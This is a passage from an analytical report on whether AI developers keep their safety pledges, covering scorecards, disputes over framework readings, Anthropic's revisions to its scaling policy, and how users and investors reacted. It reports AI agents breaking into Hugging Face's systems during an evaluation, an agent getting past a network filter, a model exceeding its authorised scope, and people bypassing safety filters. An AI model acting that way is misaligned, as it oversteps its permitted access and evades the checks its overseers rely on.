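| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
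| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The average score of the six companies included in every edition rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, then fell to 1.63. Meta's score has doubled since the first edition, and it is the only company that improved in the latest one.

Meta's progress, apparently the best evidence that scorecards influence developers, is less convincing on inspection. Its rise from sixth to fourth place in July 2026 owes more to competitors' falling scores than to its own improvement. It would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai fell below that level. Reviewers did credit Meta with real additions, including more evaluations and rewards for people who report catastrophic risks in its models. But they also noticed a change of attitude after a leadership reshuffle, which could explain the improvement without any influence from the index.

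The Seoul deadline is another plausible cause of the early gains. It fell between December 2024 and July 2025, a period in which the safety-framework grades of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all rose, while Z.ai, which had published no framework, stayed on an F. More recently, companies have updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The index covers the leading developers, so there is no similar group of unscored companies to compare them with.

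The scores are not strictly comparable across editions either, because the July 2026 edition added two indicators on incidents and military use, and the panel gained a new member. A company's score could fall under the new criteria without any change in what it does, or rise because it published a fuller description of existing practices. A fuller description would help observers but would not by itself make the models safer.

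Participation in the institute's survey gives no clear sign of growing influence. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of the eight rated companies took part in the December 2025 edition. In July 2026, five of nine did. Meta answered, but xAI, which had answered in 2025, did not, even though answering is one of the 37 indicators. A company that stops cooperating therefore loses credit directly, as well as the chance to supply favourable evidence.

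Scorecards may have more influence through campaigners than through companies' wish for a good grade. Wang and colleagues describe Kogen's 2024 study of an index that rates telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights. Kogen examined internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, and concluded that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use. A scorecard's effects may therefore appear in what campaigners and officials demand after its publication, as well as in the next grades.

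### Unsuitable criteria and missing pledges

Some criteria suit closed models better than open ones. One indicator in the index is whether developers stop users from removing safeguards by further training. This is very hard for a developer like Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, because anyone can download them. Wang and colleagues accept a related criticism, that the White House pledges made the same demands of very different companies and asked some that largely do not develop models to guard model weights.

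The criticism justifies separate criteria for some safeguards, but it does not explain most of Mistral's result. A developer of open models can publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and answer a survey as easily as any other developer. Mistral had promised a framework at Seoul. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also publish model weights, and both scored higher than xAI.

The institute also campaigns, which could bias its scorecard. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute counts this statement among its own projects, and a developer can reject it without breaking any pledge. The outside panel offers some protection against bias, but the institute chooses the indicators, so it would be better to report agreement with its policy positions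 separately.

Tracking could also discourage developers from making pledges. Suppose a pledge earns a developer 2 units of goodwill, and the developer sees a 30% chance of having to break it. If exposure would lose the developer 5 units, the expected loss is 1.5 and the pledge is worth making. If better tracking raises the loss from exposure to 10, the expected loss is 3 and the developer makes no pledge. Observers then lose a promise that the developer would probably have kept, while a competitor that never promised anything attracts no criticism.

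Scorecards of specific pledges are especially vulnerable to this problem. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral never signed the White House commitments, so they are missing from Wang and colleagues' results, while Apple, which signed, came last. The index avoids this by grading companies against common standards whether or not they have promised to meet them, and all three non-signatories failed in July 2026. In the example, if observers also withdrew 2 units of goodwill from developers that made no pledge, the developer would lose 2 units by staying silent and only 1 by pledging, so it would pledge.

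Scorecards can reward empty promises if they give credit for signing alone. The July 2026 reviewers gave companies without a safety framework some credit for having signed safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Z.ai still had no framework more than a year after the date by which it had promised to publish one, but it got a D− for its safety framework. Trackers can avoid this by giving credit for a pledge only until its deadline, and after that only for keeping it.

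## What developers did when a pledge became costly

Individual cases show more than grades do about how developers act when a promise becomes hard to keep. In the best-known cases, the company said that the report was still coming, that the pledge did not cover the model in question, or that the pledge had to change. It rarely admitted to breaking the pledge.

### A report that was still on its way

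Google had promised in the White House commitments to publish safety reports for models beyond the industry frontier, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one. Google could hardly argue that the model was out of scope, since it was advertising the model as its most capable yet and the leader on common benchmarks.

Anyone could see that the report was missing. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025). A week later Google still had not published one. The spokesperson did not say whether Google had submitted the model to the British or American government's testing institute, although Google had promised at Seoul to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks.

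The White House pledge sets no deadline for publishing a report, so Google could say that it was late rather than in breach. But a report is most useful before people start to rely on a model, and each week of delay makes it less useful. OpenAI had also published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks after releasing it.

In both cases, the reports were late even though people were almost certain to notice, so better monitoring would not have helped much. The companies apparently expected the reaction to a late report to harm them less than a later launch would.

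### Disputed readings at OpenAI and Google

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI says in the introduction to its safety report that it is activating the associated safeguards, but concedes on page 29 that they may not appear to meet the standard in its Preparedness Framework. In its defence, OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for.

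The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler of Guidelight both concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the release, so OpenAI's reading prevailed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. This weakens OpenAI's reading, because if the company could not test for long-range autonomy either, the same caution would have led it to assume that the model had this ability too.

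Google's case is harder to judge. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, and that Google had therefore spent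 seven days citing evaluations of the older one.

That inference is plausible but unproven. It may also matter less than it seems, because a score that nearly triples is a material increase in performance whichever model produced it. The framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits Google to running evaluations but not to publishing them. If Google ran the additional evaluations before launch, it may have kept this pledge while telling the public almost nothing about how it did so.

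### The threshold xAI set aside

xAI met the Seoul deadline of February 2025 with a draft framework that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, and it published a fuller version six months later. This version contained an unusually clear rule: xAI would not deploy a model that gave dishonest answers more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a MASK score of 71.9%. The company's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it carries out tasks by itself, as coding models do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it can only fall just under the limit if it is the rate of dishonest answers.)

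An exemption for coding models might be defensible, but xAI had finished writing its policy only a week earlier and could have included one. The best test of whether a company sincerely holds a narrow reading of its pledge is probably when it announced that reading. Gallagher reports no case in which OpenAI, Google or xAI did so before needing it. Her group campaigns for stricter rules, so her account deserves some caution, but in the replies she reports, OpenAI and xAI dispute what the pledges meant rather than what the companies did.

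### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has published far more about its pledge than the other companies have about theirs, and its critics have argued about it at much greater length. It adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels.

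The policy grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's models at the time needed only ASL-2. A model that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons would need ASL-3, with stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. If a model was about to reach a threshold and the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

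Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces the clause through successive versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could also revise the whole policy, and has done so at least eight times. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

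| Version | Effective | Main changes to what Anthropic had promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Regular evaluations every six months instead of three; a new threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it develops models at the current one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
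| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause; clarifies the AI-research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
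| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the AI-research threshold again; fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Several of the earlier changes came after a rule had become burdensome. In its public log of updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the policy during the first year. For example, it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and it doubled the interval between evaluations. It deserves credit for the disclosure, since outsiders could not have discovered a three-day delay. But its main conclusion, that its rules needed more flexibility, was also convenient for the company.

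The log is less informative about version 2.1. It lists the changes as minor and omits Anthropic's removal of the promise, which is recorded only in the changelog at the back of the policy. This was an open rewrite in the sense that the change was public, though few people would have found it.

Anthropic made the change in May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into effect. The old text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excludes all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argues that the main danger at this level is many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get it by tricking the model than through a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument may be sound, but a company about to miss its own standard would have made the same change at the same time.

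By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a case that it had identified and reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy. The only AI-research threshold left was much higher and applied to a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

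### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests had turned out to be too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that governments had been slow to act. It also cited a report by the think tank RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

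The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, but security against theft by states is now only a recommendation to the industry. Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with stronger safeguards and could weaken them if others did not match them, while now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

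Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes that it has a significant lead. It will also delay, if necessary, to match its competitors when it has strong evidence that all those with such models can show that the models are safe. Neither promise applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely situation and the one in which a pause would be hardest. Outsiders could not easily tell whether either condition held, because both depend on Anthropic's assessment of its rivals.

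Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, which is due every three to six months and covers all its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. In it, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and disclose important departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals pose similar dangers, it must explain this too, and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misaligned models as numbered claims, such as that harm from known misalignment is likely to be small, and then lists ways the analysis could be wrong.

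Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of nonbinding goals that the company describes as ambitious but achievable. By April 2026 it had met two of them, but one was simply to launch some research projects on security. A more demanding goal was for Anthropic's internal methods to find ways around its own filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of the bounties it had run since April. The goal was specific and dated, and readers can see what Anthropic compared, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

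Version 3.0 in effect replaces a pledge about conduct with pledges about disclosure. Outsiders can easily check whether a Risk Report has been published, but not whether it is complete.

The revisions since then have not made the policy easier to check. In version 3.0, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" fairly well-equipped teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, it has covered models that can replace a scarce world-class specialist in creating weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold requires a more capable model but a smaller disaster, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic raised or lowered it. Anthropic has also added, presumably sincerely, that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require a pause, but nothing it did could violate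 that statement.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives the fullest defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He presents the defence as his personal views and takes significant responsibility for the change.

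He denies that the original purpose was to make companies pause on their own. METR's first article on the subject suggested an escape clause for developers whose rivals rushed ahead, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. He concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company is responsible for that impression. Revising the policy was still difficult, and took a year from when he began pushing for the change in February 2025.

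Karnofsky's second argument is that a public goal can drive work even if the company could abandon it. To protect its models against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), Anthropic needed the cooperation of many teams with other priorities. He thinks the company would not have reached the same standard without the policy. He attributes most of the pressure to everyone knowing that the company had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders would be embarrassed and annoyed if it failed.

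This testimony is useful evidence of how reputation works inside a company, but it does not separate the effect of embarrassment from other pressures. When Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards, its policy still called for a pause if they were not ready. Karnofsky doubts that the prospect of a pause added much pressure, because staff never sacrificed everything else to meet the goals. The Roadmap will be a better test of whether embarrassment matters, but still an imperfect one because Anthropic picks goals it expects to reach.

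His third argument concerns honesty. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed attackers, which he thought Anthropic could achieve only by pausing, potentially for years, or by measures with a similar effect. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

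Karnofsky's account is the best available sign that AI developers can face the same problem as Ely and Välimäki's mechanic, who avoided necessary repairs because they made him look dishonest. But removing the penalty for an honest finding is a drastic remedy, because it removes the safeguard too. Anthropic could also have reduced the distortion by letting someone with no stake in the result decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

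Karnofsky doubts that a pause by one company would persuade anybody. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects developers to spend a long time unable to show either, and fears that a company that paused during that time would look alarmist while its competitors found it easier to raise money and recruit. He does not rule out a pause in the right circumstances, but does not think anyone can specify them in advance.

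### What outsiders had relied on

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, reports in a reply to Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He says employees often dismissed the objection that Anthropic could change the text. He therefore regards version 3.0 as a meaningful breach of a promise, even if the policy's terms allowed the change.

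Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic employees Habryka quoted, answered that he had been explaining the conditions under which the policy required a pause and had not claimed that those conditions would never change. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them.

The analogy shows what is wrong with judging the pledge by its text alone. The user asked because she wanted to know what would happen to her messages. People who asked Anthropic about its policy likewise wanted to know what it would do, and some made decisions based on the answer. Habryka thinks the security promises misled people who worked on AI strategy into assuming that Anthropic would be able to keep its models from foreign governments, which he had considered unrealistic from the start. He also argues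 that the AI safety field put much of its talent into evaluations meant to trigger conditional pledges of this kind, and that this effort was largely wasted.

His evidence is limited because the conversations he recalls were mostly private and Anthropic's staff did not all understand the policy in the same way. Karnofsky's earlier writing on if-then commitments also mentioned escape clauses, and Habryka accepts that Karnofsky was clear and consistent with him. But a company benefits from its employees' assurances when it recruits and answers critics, so it is fair to count them as part of its record. The text could also be read more sceptically. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

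Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and invoked the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its models added. Or it could have openly dropped the promise and offered more transparency instead, which is what it did. They prefer the third option because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

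They also point out that under the old policy, releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. If Anthropic instead calls the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and justifies the release there, it will not provoke the same reaction. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the transparency. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level.

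On balance, version 3.0 openly rewrote the written policy and did not breach it. Anthropic announced, explained and published the change before, by its own account, any model had reached the levels at which the old promise would have required a pause. That is better conduct than breaking a rule and then denying that it applied. But the case also shows that a promise the developer can amend gives little assurance once the safeguard becomes very burdensome. Observers who had treated the pause commitment as a prediction of Anthropic's behaviour were mistaken, and its employees had encouraged the mistake.

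### Safeguards and pauses that cost something

Developers have also kept pledges that were burdensome to carry out. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the clearest example. The company built filters that screen user requests and model responses, and it limited how fast data can leave its systems, which makes stolen model weights harder to move. The filters sometimes block legitimate customers, and staff have to decide who gets an exemption.

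People disagree about how well the safeguards work. Habryka estimated that a determined person could get past any model's protections in about ten hours. Others in the discussion pointed out that his example involved chemical weapons, which the safeguards did not cover at the time. The researchers behind that example said they later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work, and that the weakness they reported was then fixed.

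The law probably does not explain this case, because California's SB 53 was not yet in force. Reputation inside the company seems to have mattered, if Karnofsky is right. But Anthropic also says it could implement ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, and that this might not be true of higher levels. It kept the ASL-3 promise and rewrote the one it could not carry out on those terms, as the repeated-game inequality would predict for a company that loses less trust by amending a pledge than by breaking it.

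OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. On 18 August the company said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI would suspend all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI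 had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions fit OpenAI's framework, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at that level for cybersecurity on 1 September. But self-interest is enough to explain the pauses, and the framework may have added little. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. A company whose software breaks into other companies' systems has to fear lawsuits and new regulation, and a model that exceeds its authority is dangerous to customers.

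A pause that no incident prompted would be better evidence, and Anthropic announced what looks like one on 30 November 2026. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision and called the delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that the company may extend the delay. Accounts differ on what was paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

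Nothing in version 3.4 clearly required this delay. However, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* article, stated eleven days earlier that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part applied to training, Anthropic may have been keeping a pledge rather than acting voluntarily. Either way, outsiders cannot see when a company begins a training run, so they have to trust the company about both the old date and the new one.

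The motives are just as hard to establish. Anthropic had recently listed its shares, and they rose 8% on the news, so the delay may have hurt the company less than six weeks of lost time would suggest. Amodei also used the same essay to argue for legislation that would bind his competitors. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an earlier exchange in which Amodei defended the company's record with a list of sacrifices, including strict biological filters, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial but thinks other considerations forced the company to act in several cases.

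Karnofsky did not believe that any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. These pauses have not proved him wrong so far, since OpenAI paused after serious incidents and Anthropic paused after dropping its promise to do so. Companies do sometimes slow down, but it is hard to predict when from their written commitments.

### The cases outsiders cannot see

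Each of these cases became public for a reason that had little to do with how serious it was. Journalists could see that Google's report was missing. xAI had set a numerical limit, and the score was available to compare with it. OpenAI conceded the disputed point in its own safety report. Google gave grounds for suspicion by releasing another model a week later. Anthropic published both its old policy and its new one, and its 2024 lapses became known only because it listed them.

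A count of known cases is a poor measure of how often developers break their pledges, because some breaches are easier to detect than others. Suppose developers break 20 pledges to publish reports and 20 pledges to test thoroughly, and outsiders detect 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The public record will contain 18 missing reports and two inadequate tests. A reader would conclude that developers take testing more seriously than publishing, though they broke the same number of each kind of pledge.

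Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic takes up most of this history largely because it made the most specific promise and kept the most detailed log of its changes. The bias can also make developers look better than they should, because they choose what to announce. A company has much more reason to publicise a six-week delay than a safety test it shortened by six weeks.

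Outsiders can probably learn least from the record about the most important pledges. Karnofsky felt pressure to find that Anthropic's models fell below the dangerous thresholds, and he believes the company resisted it. If another developer gave in and recorded a dangerous model as just below the threshold, it would appear to outsiders to have kept its pledge.

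## Whether customers, investors, staff and governments act on the record

A public breach of a safety commitment harms a developer only if someone reacts to it. People's decisions about money, jobs and contracts are better evidence of whether they will react than their answers to polls. Many tell pollsters that they want AI companies to be careful, but saying so requires no sacrifice.

### What the public says it wants

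In late February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and lost the contract. Because the company publicly lost business by keeping its stated limits, the dispute is the best available test of whether customers, investors, staff and governments reward developers for keeping them.

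Public opinion was broadly on Anthropic's side. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) of 1,976 American adults on 25 February, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on the use of their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. People who miss a public ultimatum from the military are unlikely to notice a change to the text of a safety framework.

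Opinion also split by party. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* described the dispute to 1,541 registered voters in March, and 47% sided with Anthropic while 31% sided with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Democrats backed the company by 78% to 4%, while Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%. A developer can therefore lose some people's trust by keeping its word, even as it gains the trust of others.

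General surveys suggest that the public hardly distinguishes between developers. CNBC and the polling company Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine industry figures to handle AI responsibly. According to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026), about 75% distrusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and about 70% distrusted each of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. xAI had just failed the AI Safety Index that ranked Anthropic first.

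Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,566 voters in which views of Amodei were 33 points more negative than positive, and views of Altman 51 points. Asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. Google came first with 10%. If people distrust careful and careless developers almost equally, a good record earns a developer little public trust, so it has little of that trust to lose if its record worsens.

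Distrust also doesn't stop people from using AI products. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened.

### What users did

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic lost its contract, and some users called for a boycott of ChatGPT. Using data from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower, Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that on Saturday 28 February, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store, up from 124th a month earlier.

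Yet ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users in the United States than a week earlier. If one user in a thousand deletes the app on a normal day (an invented figure), quadrupling that rate still removes only four in a thousand. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

It is less clear how many of Claude's new users stayed. Three representative surveys by Epoch AI and Ipsos put weekly use of Claude at 3.0% of American adults in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. This trend is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant after correcting for Epoch AI's testing of ten services. The first survey also took place after the boycott began, so there is no pre-boycott baseline.

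Other measures conflict on whether Claude's March gains lasted. TechRadar (2026) reported that Claude's share of referrals from chatbots to websites more than doubled in March to 2.91%, then slipped to 2.66% in April. But The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) describes payment data on about 28 million American consumers, in which the number of paying Claude customers rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May and kept growing after the March spike.

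The dispute cannot explain all of this, because ChatGPT was already losing market share. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* puts ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market at 69.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% a year later. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed 2,439 people paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. By the end of June, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT. But these people had chosen to pay for Claude before the dispute, and may simply have come to prefer it.

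Altman responded to the backlash by admitting that OpenAI should not have rushed out the deal and announcing plans to amend it to exclude domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. A company may give way to a small boycott because it fears a larger one, so the number of users lost probably understates the pressure on OpenAI.

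### What business buyers did

Large business customers matter more to revenue than people who delete an app. On the corporate-spending platform Ramp, 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*.

The criteria buyers say they weigh have little to do with safety pledges. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at large companies for the venture capital firm a16z. The executives attributed Anthropic's gains in software development and data analysis to rapid improvements in capability. They also valued trust, but by this they mostly meant accurate answers, secure data and familiar suppliers. The sample was not random, and a16z has invested in OpenAI. In a survey by the analyst firm Futurum, buyers similarly favored criteria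 that protect themselves, with data handling and privacy controls (51%) ranking just above price (45%).

Buyers who did want to punish a developer could often switch to a model they were already using or testing. In the a16z survey, 81% of respondents were using or testing at least three model families, although it also found that switching was getting more expensive.

The table shows the share of American businesses on Ramp that paid each developer. The figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the September update already mentioned, and Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

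| Month of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains that Ramp changed its method in the middle of the year, so the figures for April and June are not strictly comparable. Still, Anthropic's share rose by 15 points between January and April, the period in which it refused the Pentagon's terms and its pause commitment ended. OpenAI's share rose by about a point between June and September, despite the Hugging Face attack in July.

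So neither company lost business customers overall after its lapse. But these figures count firms, not spending, so they would not show a large customer keeping a small subscription while moving most of its work to a competitor. There appears to be no good study of whether buyers leave a developer because it broke a safety pledge. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of a group of buyers about a real breach and comparing what the two halves spend over the following year.

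### What investors reward

There also seems to be no event study that isolates the effect of a broken safety pledge on a developer's share price. OpenAI is not listed, Anthropic has been listed only since 19 November 2026, and a missing safety report is very minor relative to the whole business of Google or Meta.

Existing studies suggest that investors watch capabilities closely. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that firms whose shares are more sensitive to AI earn higher returns, especially around major model releases. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined 31 firms after news of an advance in February 2026. Shares fell most at the firms whose revenue the advance most directly threatened, though the paper describes this result as exploratory.

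Risk seems to matter less consistently to investors. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to measure firms' exposure to four kinds of AI risk. Only misinformation risk was consistently related to stock returns, which the study links to news about policy and regulation. The study does not show how investors treat a developer that breaks a commitment.

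Anthropic's finances seem to offer the strongest evidence that nobody minds when a developer drops a safety commitment. Just after the company dropped its pause commitment, its reported run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to over $47 billion in May. Its valuation approached $965 billion when it filed to go public in June and reached $1.5 trillion when it listed.

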